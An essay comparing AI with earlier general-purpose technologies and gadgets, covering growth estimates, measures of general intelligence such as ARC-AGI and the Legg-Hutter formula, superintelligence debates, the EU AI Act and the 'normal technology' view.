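No real dynamo has been inexhaustible, as the one in the example appears to be. New applications eventually become harder to find or less valuable, and growth fades. A better research method can offset this for a while, but a one-off improvement only raises growth to a higher steady rate. For growth to keep accelerating, each method would have to speed up the discovery of the next, which some people expect from AI that automates research.

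### The light bulb, the microwave oven and the smartphone

The light bulb is an awkward example of an invention that leads to no others. Baily and colleagues concede in a footnote that demand for lighting brought about central power stations. Thomas Edison opened the first one in New York, on Pearl Street, in September 1882 to sell electric light. It began with 82 customers and had 508 by 1884, according to cultureNOW's *Pearl Street Station*. Households accounted for only part of the demand. The Edison Papers, an archive at Rutgers University, describe a district of banks, brokerages and offices, and hardly any American homes had electric light seventeen years after the station opened.

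Lighting also helped bring electric motors into factories. People wanted light mostly at night, so Edison's company had generators to spare during the day. It could supply motors at little extra cost, and it encouraged businesses to install them. Although the bulb created a market for a technology with many more uses, it still fits the light-bulb class because it only gave light.

Video gamers wanted realistic graphics, and chipmakers such as Nvidia met the demand with graphics processors that perform many simple calculations at once. In 2007 Nvidia introduced software that let programmers use these chips for other kinds of computing. Five years later, researchers in Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose success helped to set off the current boom in AI. So even sales of a gadget can fund the early development of a general-purpose technology.

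The microwave oven shows that an invention can be very valuable without being general-purpose. Many households own one, and by the estimate that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted, microwaves have saved trillions of dollars' worth of time. But the microwave has few uses, and decades of improvement have made it cheaper without giving it new ones. It led to further products, such as microwave popcorn and certain ready meals, but these stayed within the kitchen. It also has close substitutes, such as the stove. Bekar and colleagues treat washing machines, toasters and other appliances as products that electricity made possible, and the microwave belongs on the same list.

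The smartphone is much harder to classify, and it matters more because so many people compare AI with it. It is a gadget that households buy, but it is also a platform for which outsiders write software. Ride-hailing, mobile payment and short-video apps all developed on it, and it kept getting faster, cheaper and more capable for years. On a quick reading, it passes all three of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's tests.

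Bekar and colleagues offer a good reason to resist that reading. They argue that a general-purpose technology is almost always an evolving body of knowledge about how to do something, embodied in many artefacts, rather than a single artefact. Electricity, for example, includes the dynamo, the transformer and the transmission line, none of which was "the" critical invention. By the same reasoning, the smartphone is part of a larger technology that includes chips, software and the internet. Most of what people do on a phone depends on that larger technology, and they could do much of it on a laptop. The phone itself put a connected computer with a camera and a location sensor in almost everyone's pocket. This made some new services practical, so calling the phone a mere appliance would also be wrong.

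Productivity growth was modest in the smartphone years, even though smartphones, cloud computing and earlier forms of machine learning were all mature by then. Baily and colleagues cite this as a reason to temper expectations of AI. The warning is fair but not conclusive. If the phone was one application of a technology that had been spreading since the 1970s, nobody should have expected it to produce its own surge in productivity growth. People who call AI "another smartphone" may therefore be comparing it with one late product of the computer age or with the computer age as a whole, which is far larger.

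### Whether the category explains anything

Cases like these lead some historians to doubt that the category is useful. The economic historian Alexander Field called it one of the most successful "memes" in his discipline, and he did not mean it purely as praise. He pointed out that a single-purpose machine such as the cotton gin can have enormous consequences, while something with general uses, such as the felt-tipped pen, can be a marginal improvement. He also questioned whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to belong in one category. Even economists sympathetic to the idea have worried about how many technologies people include. David and Wright remarked of one list, which ran from the waterwheel to lasers and flexible manufacturing, that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

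Bekar and colleagues reply that the cotton gin is not a counterexample, because nobody claims that only general-purpose technologies can have large effects. The felt-tipped pen fails one of their six criteria because it has close substitutes in other writing tools. They answer the complaint about fuzzy boundaries by saying that economists also find it useful to separate monopolies from competitive industries, although real industries fall everywhere in between.

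These are reasonable answers to Field's examples, but the rule about substitutes works much better in hindsight. In the early 1890s a steam engine was a very close substitute for an electric motor, and in large factories it was usually cheaper. Electricity became irreplaceable only after people invented things that could not run on steam. Bekar and colleagues accept that technologies become general-purpose over time. They think the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, with no obvious date for the change. People want to classify AI now, while the criteria are hardest to apply.

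Some economists require a general-purpose technology to have a large effect on the whole economy. Bekar and colleagues leave this out of their definition so that they can ask when such effects occur. They cite lasers, which hospitals, shops and astronomers all use and which made many new things possible, but which caused no great upheaval because they fitted easily into the existing economy. Leaving out the size of the effect makes the concept more coherent, but it means that calling AI a general-purpose technology does not tell us how much growth to expect, or when. The label does support a more modest inference, which we would have no grounds to make about a microwave oven, that the first uses are a poor guide to the later ones and that many of the gains will depend on inventions and reorganisation that have not happened yet.

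### How well generative AI fits

Researchers were testing AI against these criteria before ChatGPT existed. Klinger and colleagues started from about 134,000 computing papers posted online and picked out those on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. They found that deep learning research had grown rapidly, spread into new fields and influenced work in those fields, and concluded that deep learning fitted the definition. However, research papers show what scientists are studying and provide little evidence of what factories and offices are doing.

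Baily and colleagues examined generative AI and found the evidence strongest for continuing improvement. They looked for improvements at a given cost, because spending ten times as much to make a model better raises productivity only if the results are worth the extra cost. Better algorithms alone halved the cost of training a comparable model about every eight months through 2024. Hardware also improved. A $349 graphics card from 2007 cost $1,163 for each trillion calculations per second, compared with about $20 for a $299 card from 2024.

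As follow-on inventions, they cite coding assistants, robots that take instructions in ordinary language, and systems that product designers now set up to generate many designs instead of drawing each one themselves. Some of their examples are weaker than they look. JP Morgan's contract-review software, which the bank credited with saving 360,000 hours of work by lawyers and loan officers, dates from 2017 or earlier, so it is evidence about older forms of AI. The agents and interfaces that have appeared since 2022 are more relevant, but it is still hard to tell how many of them save their users more than they cost.

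Widespread use was the hardest criterion to establish, partly because survey results differ widely. The US Census Bureau found that about 9 percent of firms used AI in mid-2025, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 72 percent a year earlier. Both figures can be right, because the surveys cover different firms and define use differently. The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms, many of them small, whether they used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. McKinsey surveys mostly large corporations and counts any firm that uses AI in at least one business function, such as marketing. A survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 found that nearly 40 percent used generative AI in 2024, which suggests that many employees were using it without a formal decision by their employers.

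By 2026 the use of generative AI had spread but remained uneven, with only about one in seven workers in the PwC survey using it daily. Electric motors were at a similar stage between 1899 and 1909, when their share of factory power rose from under 5 percent to 25 percent. AI reached that stage faster, in less than four years, but opening a chatbot requires much less commitment than rewiring a factory.

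Experiments show that the tools can save a lot of time on particular tasks:

- Noy and Zhang gave about 450 professionals short writing assignments and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access finished about 40 percent faster, and graders rated their work higher.
- Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a small web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161.
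- Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems per hour, and new staff gained the most.

All three studies used systems now several generations old, so they probably understate what current models can do on the same tasks. They may overstate the benefit to a whole firm, since programmers also attend meetings, read other people's code and wait for approvals. McKinsey found in 2025 that more than 80 percent of companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings. In the factories David studied, the motor itself saved very little, but reorganising the plant brought large gains. By contrast, AI's saving on a single task is already large, but many firms have not yet reorganised around it.

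Generative AI may also be an invention of a method of invention. Baily and colleagues conclude that it is, and the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) considers it likely. Generative AI can fill gaps in blurred or incomplete scientific images, search large bodies of text for patterns, and help researchers write up their work. But good measurements of its effect on research were scarce in 2025. Early drafts by Baily and colleagues relied on a paper reporting that AI had greatly sped up discovery at a materials laboratory. They removed it after the author's university and prominent economists questioned whether the work was genuine. AI's more recent mathematical results are much better evidence, at least for mathematics. In fields where scientists have to grow cells or build prototypes, faster reasoning removes only some of the delay.

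### Why the growth estimates differ

Economists who agree on most of this evidence still differ by a factor of ten or more about how much AI will add to growth. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT gave one of the lowest estimates. He estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of the economy's tasks, and that within ten years it would be profitable to use it for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of the economy. He assumed an average cost saving of 14.4 percent on these tasks. Multiplying the two figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He thought even this was probably too high, because the early experiments had tested tasks that are easy to learn.

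Goldman Sachs had published a much higher figure in 2023. Its economists expected AI to add nearly 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth in the ten years after widespread adoption. They assumed that AI could take over about a quarter of current work. Acemoglu's figure is for output relative to labour and capital together, rather than labour alone, but that difference accounts for only a small part of the gap.

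Much of the disagreement is about the numbers being multiplied. Acemoglu took the 23 percent from a study of computer vision, in which a firm often has to pay for a custom system before it can automate anything. Language models that firms can rent by the month should be profitable for more tasks. If AI could affect half of all tasks, half of those were profitable to automate and the average saving was 25 percent, the same method would give 6.25 percent over ten years, nearly ten times his result. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did a similar calculation based on their own reading of the research and got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68.

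The other disagreement is about which class of invention AI belongs to. Acemoglu's calculation counts savings on tasks that people already do, but not the gains from follow-on inventions. He deliberately left out revolutionary changes in science because he thought them unlikely to matter much within ten years. In a second approach, Aghion and Bunel assumed that AI would raise growth about as much as electricity or information technology had, which gave them 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. This approach includes follow-on inventions, but it assumes that AI will be as fruitful as two of the most successful technologies in history.

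Aggregate figures cannot yet decide between Acemoglu's view and the dynamo comparison. Acemoglu would expect the small effect that Federal Reserve staff have found so far. The dynamo comparison also predicts a small effect at first, since American manufacturers spent decades installing motors before their productivity took off. Optimists can therefore use it to excuse any number of disappointing years. A more informative test would compare firms that have rebuilt their work around AI with firms that have only added it to existing jobs. If the dynamo comparison holds, the rebuilt firms should pull ahead, as factories with unit drive pulled ahead of those that had only replaced the steam engine.

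## Fixed functions, programmability and general intelligence

An electric motor only turns a shaft. It is general only in the sense that people have found many uses for this, such as driving a loom, a crane or a lathe. When people call AI general, they often mean that one system is competent at many different tasks. Computers and phones are general in that they can run any program somebody writes for them. Confusing these meanings can easily make the comparison between AI and gadgets misleading.

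### Many uses, any program, many skills

The British mathematician Alan Turing worked out the theory of the programmable machine in 1936. He imagined a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a table of rules such as "in state 3, if the square holds a 1, erase it and move left". Each table defines a different machine, such as one for adding or one for sorting. But a table of rules is itself a string of symbols, so it can go on the tape like any other data. Turing designed one machine that reads another machine's table from the tape, looks up what that machine would do next, does it, and repeats. With enough tape and time, this universal machine can do anything the others can.

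Apart from their limited memory, phones and laptops are universal machines, and so is the cheap chip that runs the timer in many electronic toasters. The toaster is still a fixed-function device, meaning that its maker permanently sets its range of tasks, because the owner has no way to replace the single program stored in the chip. A phone can run new programs, but the know-how comes from the people who write them. It can identify a bird from its song because somebody built an app for that, and before the app existed, no owner could have got the phone to work out a method for itself.

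Universality is also a weaker property than it sounds, because the theory assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. Universality alone therefore doesn't guarantee thinking machines. Kevin Kelly notes the same assumption in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* and concludes that very humanlike thinking would have to run on something very like human tissue. But we can't infer much from this about what silicon can do, because a system may solve a problem quickly without working as a person would. Kelly himself expects machines to think differently from people.

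| System | Who fixes its function | Who supplies a method for a new task | How wide its competence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | The manufacturer | Nobody; a new task needs a new machine | One task |
| Pocket calculator | The manufacturer | The user, who breaks the problem into sums | Arithmetic |
| Chess program (Deep Blue) | Its programmers | Programmers, who must rework it | Chess |
| Smartphone | App developers, on hardware the maker supplies | Programmers | None of its own; its apps cover a lot |
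| AlphaZero | Researchers, who choose the game and supply its rules | The system, by playing against itself | Chess, shogi and Go, after separate training for each |
| Language model | The user, in each request, within the developer's limits | Mostly the model | Wide but uneven |
| AI agent | The user sets a goal and the agent picks the steps | The agent, which may write its own tools | As wide as its model's, plus what its tools add |

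AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, falls between the chess program and the language model. Its developers gave it the rules of a game but no strategy, and it learned chess by playing about 44 million games against itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", accept that this was very different from how people used to develop game programs. But in a passage that AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes, they add that self-driving cars took over two decades to go through a similar learning process, because cars have to practise on real roads, where errors can have serious consequences. People still had to find AlphaZero a task with exact rules, a clear winner and a way to practise without such consequences, whereas a language model often needs only a description of the task in plain words.

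### What chess programs lack

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Twelve years later, a program called Pocket Fritz, running on an HTC phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine and a half points out of ten, a score worthy of a world champion. Its skill at chess did not make the phone a different kind of device. Such programs lack the ability to adapt. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter explained in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

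Skill at a task is much stronger evidence of general intelligence in a person than in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, as the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) noted in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn, and could have learned many other things with it. A chess program may owe its strength entirely to the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a given task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. His argument gives AI's critics a principled reason not to infer general intelligence from any single skill, although AI's defenders have long complained, often fairly, that critics stop calling a task intelligent as soon as a machine can do it.

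Superhuman skill alone therefore does not stop a device from being a gadget. A toaster's maker has fixed its function, so we can be sure it will only ever toast, even if it toasts better than any human could. We can be just as sure that Deep Blue will only ever play chess and that a pocket calculator will only ever do arithmetic, though calculators have been better at it than people for fifty years. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is all we want from a machine, as it is with most gadgets.

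### A formula for general intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to capture breadth in mathematics. They started from an informal definition that condenses about 70 earlier ones: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." By an agent they mean any system that receives information and responds to it, so a chess program counts. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

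where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

- π (pi) is the system whose intelligence we want to know. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It is a rule for what the system observes and how much reward it gets after each action. The reward stands in for a goal.
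- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the system can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
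- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the system's universal intelligence.

In one of their sample environments, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins, always guessing one head is right half the time, which is the best anyone can do. With biased coins, an intelligent player would notice after a while and change the guess.

The weights are there because E is infinite, so the environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the correct next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure on which systems that try the simple explanation first do better on average.

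Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist masters the first and fails at the others, while each of two generalists does equally well in all three.

| | Weight | Specialist | Stronger generalist | Weaker generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 1/2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Second environment | 1/4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
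| Third environment | 1/8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.5** | **0.61** | **0.44** |
| Plain average | | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The weaker generalist loses to the specialist, and a generalist would need to score about 0.57 in every environment to match it. The specialist does well because it has mastered the simplest environment, which counts for more than the other two together. Both generalists would beat it if all three environments counted equally, or if it had mastered only the third, which would give it a total of 0.125. So the formula does not reward breadth in itself, and the ranking depends partly on weights that somebody has to choose before testing anything.

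Deep Blue is a specialist in a complex environment. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has a tiny weight in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, and they conclude that Deep Blue would rank below a very simple learner. Their learner keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten it picks the best action it knows, and otherwise it picks one at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it would learn easy patterns in a huge number of simple environments.

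The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure a program's length. Legg and Hutter reply that switching from one universal machine to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the second machine imitate the first. But ten extra bits divide a weight by about a thousand, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an awkward choice of machine can put almost any system near the top of the ranking. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It accepts judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Nobody can calculate a real system's score either, because no program can compute K for every environment. The formula is most useful for showing that any definition of general intelligence has to settle which tasks count and how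 much.

### Learning speed and human tests

Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system gains new skills. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it reaches higher skill on less familiar tasks with less built-in knowledge and practice. AlphaZero does poorly by this standard because it played 44 million games of chess, which would take a person hundreds of lifetimes. Legg and Hutter had wondered whether a young child, who adapts quickly but can do far less, is as intelligent as an adult. Chollet's measure favours whichever of the two gains more skill from less knowledge and practice.

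To test this kind of learning, Chollet designed a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI, for which memorised facts should be of little help. The third version, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, puts a system into a small game without telling it the rules or the goal. People could solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent. At that point, it was easy to spot skill that had been supplied in advance. The Decoder described a handwritten strategy that scored 97.1 percent on a game its writers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one.

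The gap closed within six months. In September, OpenAI's new model scored as much as 99.9 percent and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in this kind of efficiency. By late November, its *Results* page showed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97 percent, although several smaller models were still below 6 percent.

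These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. Astra scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, but only 62.7 percent when it had to rely on notes it wrote for itself. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 percent with the adapter and 70.3 percent without it. Scores with the adapter seem fairer for the comparison with gadgets, because people buy and use whole systems, while those without it are better for comparing different companies' models.

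The test also counts only the practice a system gets during the game, whereas Chollet's definition includes its earlier training. This matters because companies can train models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3 in July but improved much less on a private set of puzzle games. In one private game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than an older Claude model. The puzzles' creator, Guanghan Ning, thought the results were consistent with training on the same genre of game, though he could not tell what data Anthropic had used.

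*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class. ARC Prize says much the same about its own games, which have fixed rules and closed goals. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra meets that definition.

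*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match or exceed an educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The standard is based on tests that psychologists give to people. It covers ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

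Equal weights prevent a system from getting a high score through one skill alone, but *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that an average can still hide a crippling weakness. A person who couldn't form new memories would struggle to hold most jobs, even if they were very good at algebra. GPT-5's ten scores average 57 percent, but their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is zero because it scored zero for memory. That seems too harsh for a system that millions of people found useful, so the choice of average needs as much justification as the choice of weights.

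People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this work. Human tests also rely on this correlation, which lets us learn a lot about a person from a short test. If a machine's abilities aren't correlated, the same score will be much weaker evidence of what the machine can do on other tasks.

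### How general AI is in late 2026

General models now do work that used to require experts or specially built programs. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 100 percent on a test of exploiting security flaws, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. It scored 57.9 percent on a demanding test of software work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* notes that recent advances in cryptography have led eight technology companies and the US government to urge a rapid switch to new forms of encryption. No one built these models specifically for prime numbers or codes, and the same models draft letters and plan meals.

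Running a business has proved much harder for them. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real companies, with $1,000 for each company and no human help. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 had lost money by the end. A service that printed funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little and sold nothing. The losses are weak evidence of incompetence, since few human founders would make a profit that quickly, especially under rules that banned cold outreach. Astra ranking first without a single customer is stronger evidence.

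The same kind of agent can be reliable at one task and poor at another, even within one company's research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of new models, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models.

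Today's AI can do a wider range of tasks than Deep Blue could, but its breadth differs from a person's. If a colleague proved a famous theorem, we would trust them to learn most ordinary office jobs. We can't yet assume the same of a language model that proved one. Chollet's warning that skill at chess doesn't imply general intelligence still applies, in a weaker form, to mathematics.

### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

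Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to be much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. Kelly thinks the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence is not a single quantity. He says that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember where it left thousands of acorns, which no human could do. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection. They prefer to discuss power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and ask how technology has changed human power.

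*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 spoof by Ben Garfinkel and several co-authors, answers such objections by using them to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. As the AI Futures Project retells the argument, size isn't a single quantity either. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, and a hot-air balloon is hard to judge by weight. Yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. The spoof counters the claim that we need a single scale to compare two things, but it gives no reason to think that any AI will be plainly more intelligent than a person.

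The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten gave a more exact reply in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing center field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major league center fielder is far better at the job than Felten because they are better at all of them. A machine could be more intelligent than people in the same way, even if intelligence has many dimensions.

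Felten's point also addresses the problem of choosing weights. If one system does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, its weighted total is never lower, and it is higher if every environment has a positive weight. In the example with three environments, a system that scored 1, 0.9 and 0.9 would beat the specialist and both generalists whichever weights we picked.

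A reader commented under Felten's post that we know the component skills of a center fielder much better than those of intelligence. That is true, but Bostrom's definition refers to fields such as mathematics or medicine, and people can already judge who is good at those. The words "practically every" allow some exceptions, so how the fields are weighted could still matter in borderline cases. A critic would then have to argue that the few remaining fields count for more than all the rest.

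Kelly's better objection is about engineering. He argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each task. After two centuries of industry, he points out, no single machine can beat an average human at every physical task. But software avoids part of this problem because computers are universal, so one computer can store a thousand specialised programs and run whichever it needs. AI agents can even write those programs. When ARC Prize let Astra write code for a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting where the guards would patrol. A phone needs human programmers to do this work. Astra's breadth still requires extra time and computing power, so a small specialised program will often be more efficient.

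In some fields, it may also be impossible to do much better than people already do. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections, because chance plays too large a part, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replies that better-chosen individuals, and then teams with better methods, have overtaken the best human forecasters several times since the 1980s, so there is no reason to set the limit at current human performance. That is a good reason to doubt that today's best forecasters have reached the limit, but it doesn't show how much better forecasting can get. If many fields have limits close to human performance, Bostrom's definition will still make sense, but no system will ever meet it.

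Narayanan and Kapoor are right that power is closer to what people hope for and fear from AI. But power has no single scale either, since a central bank and a submarine are powerful in different ways. It also depends on what people connect a system to. A mediocre system in charge of an electricity grid would have more power than a brilliant one with no access to anything. Predicting an AI system's power therefore still requires knowing what it is competent to do.

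The engineer Eric Drexler accepts that AI could become superhuman in every field but doubts that it has to be a single mind. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which people automate AI research one task at a time, producing a growing collection of services. One service might design bridges and another translate contracts, each with a bounded job and bounded resources. Some would develop new services, so the collection could take on unfamiliar tasks even though no single part had general intelligence or long-term goals of its own.

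Drexler's services would be like gadgets individually but not as a collection. A bridge-design service would have a fixed function, so we could expect it to stick to bridges, but we couldn't expect a collection that makes new services on demand to stick to any one task. If people break unfamiliar problems into jobs for the different services, they keep control but slow everything down. If another service does this, it needs a broad understanding of what all the others can do, and it starts to look like the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. So far companies have mostly built one general model first and then sold narrow services based on it. That counts against his forecast of how AI would develop, but not against his claim that superhuman ability can come without a single superhuman agent.

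### Intended purpose in European law

EU lawmakers had to deal with the same distinction when they wrote the AI Act, adopted in 2024. Many of its rules depend on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. For example, a system for screening job applicants counts as high-risk, while one for recommending films usually does not. This approach works well for gadget-like products because the maker can say what they are for.

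A language model has no such list of uses, so the Act has a separate category, the "general-purpose AI model". A model belongs to it if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the company sells it. The definition covers the model's competence but not how many industries use it or how widely it has spread. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines added a rough numerical test based on the computing power used in training and on whether the model can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only plays chess doesn't qualify, however much computing power its training used.

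The Act also covers products built on these models, including chatbots that can serve many purposes. If a firm starts screening job applicants with a chatbot that was not high-risk, the firm takes on the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider, because it gave the chatbot that purpose.

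## Whether superintelligence would be one more general-purpose technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known defenders of the view that AI is very important but not exceptional. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, which puts AI far above any gadget. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in Seoul, that he and Kapoor do not mean AI is like a hammer or a toothbrush. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

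Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI will too. For this inference, a superintelligence would differ in kind from electricity if whatever slowed electricity's effect on the economy did not apply to it. People who expect a sudden transformation argue that it would differ in this way because it could develop the complementary innovations that were slow to arrive for earlier technologies, improve itself and act without a user, and because its owners could copy it as often as they liked.

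### The normal technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the usual delay by dividing technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns those methods into products. Individuals then adopt the products, and organisations and laws adapt to them. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan used programming as an example. The large language model is the invention, and a code editor built around it is the product. In the early adoption stage, people use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. Adaptation might eventually bring software tailored to each person.

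Each stage of a technology's spread can only go so fast. Products have to work outside the laboratory, and one hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Users have to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that hardly anyone used OpenAI's "thinking" models for nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. Institutions are often the slowest to change. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks.

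Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not require AI to stop improving. They expect its effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they found it strange that interest in their essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed people. For the same reason, the mathematical results of 2026 do not refute them. This makes their position more robust than that of sceptics who expect a technical ceiling, but it also means that progress in the laboratory is hardly evidence against it. Only the speed of AI's effects on the world could count against their view, and they expect those effects to take decades.

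Some critics dispute the word "normal". Yascha Mounk, interviewing Narayanan for Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, objected that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that even the Industrial Revolution is a large enough comparison. When machines replaced muscle, people could move to work that used their brains, but it is unclear what work they would move to if machines replaced brains as well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI. They also say they want people to treat AI like any other powerful general-purpose technology, not to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

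Narayanan's position seems to have shifted a little in 2026. The September 2025 guide applied the framework even to "hypothetical developments such as self-improvement", because many limits on AI lie outside the AI system. In Seoul in July 2026, he called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception matters because his opponents predict recursive self-improvement, though the two sides still disagree about how soon it will come and what it could do.

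### Whether a superintelligence would have to wait for people

Unlike electric motors, a superintelligence could help engineers redesign factories around it. To raise a factory's output, it could draw up the new layout, write the software and prepare the staff training. There are already signs that AI can find things people have missed. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, cites AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold reached about 90 percent accuracy, after human methods had levelled off at about 40 percent.

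A lack of ideas causes only part of the delay, which weakens this premise. Better designs for air traffic control have existed for a long time, and some knowledge exists only inside organisations. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan why AI couldn't learn most of what it needs from games, code and simulations, where it can practise easily. He answered that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so by performing real tasks in real organisations, which limits the speed of progress.

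The AI Futures Project replies that the limit depends on how much experience a learner needs. Self-driving cars took two decades to learn to drive, but teenagers take a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. An AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far less time inside each organisation. This is a good answer when the obstacle is know-how, but it doesn't help much with conflicts of interest. A brilliant plan for air traffic control would still need money from Congress and the consent of airlines and controllers. The group suggests that a superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. It may be right, but the suggestion assumes that persuasion can achieve a great deal.

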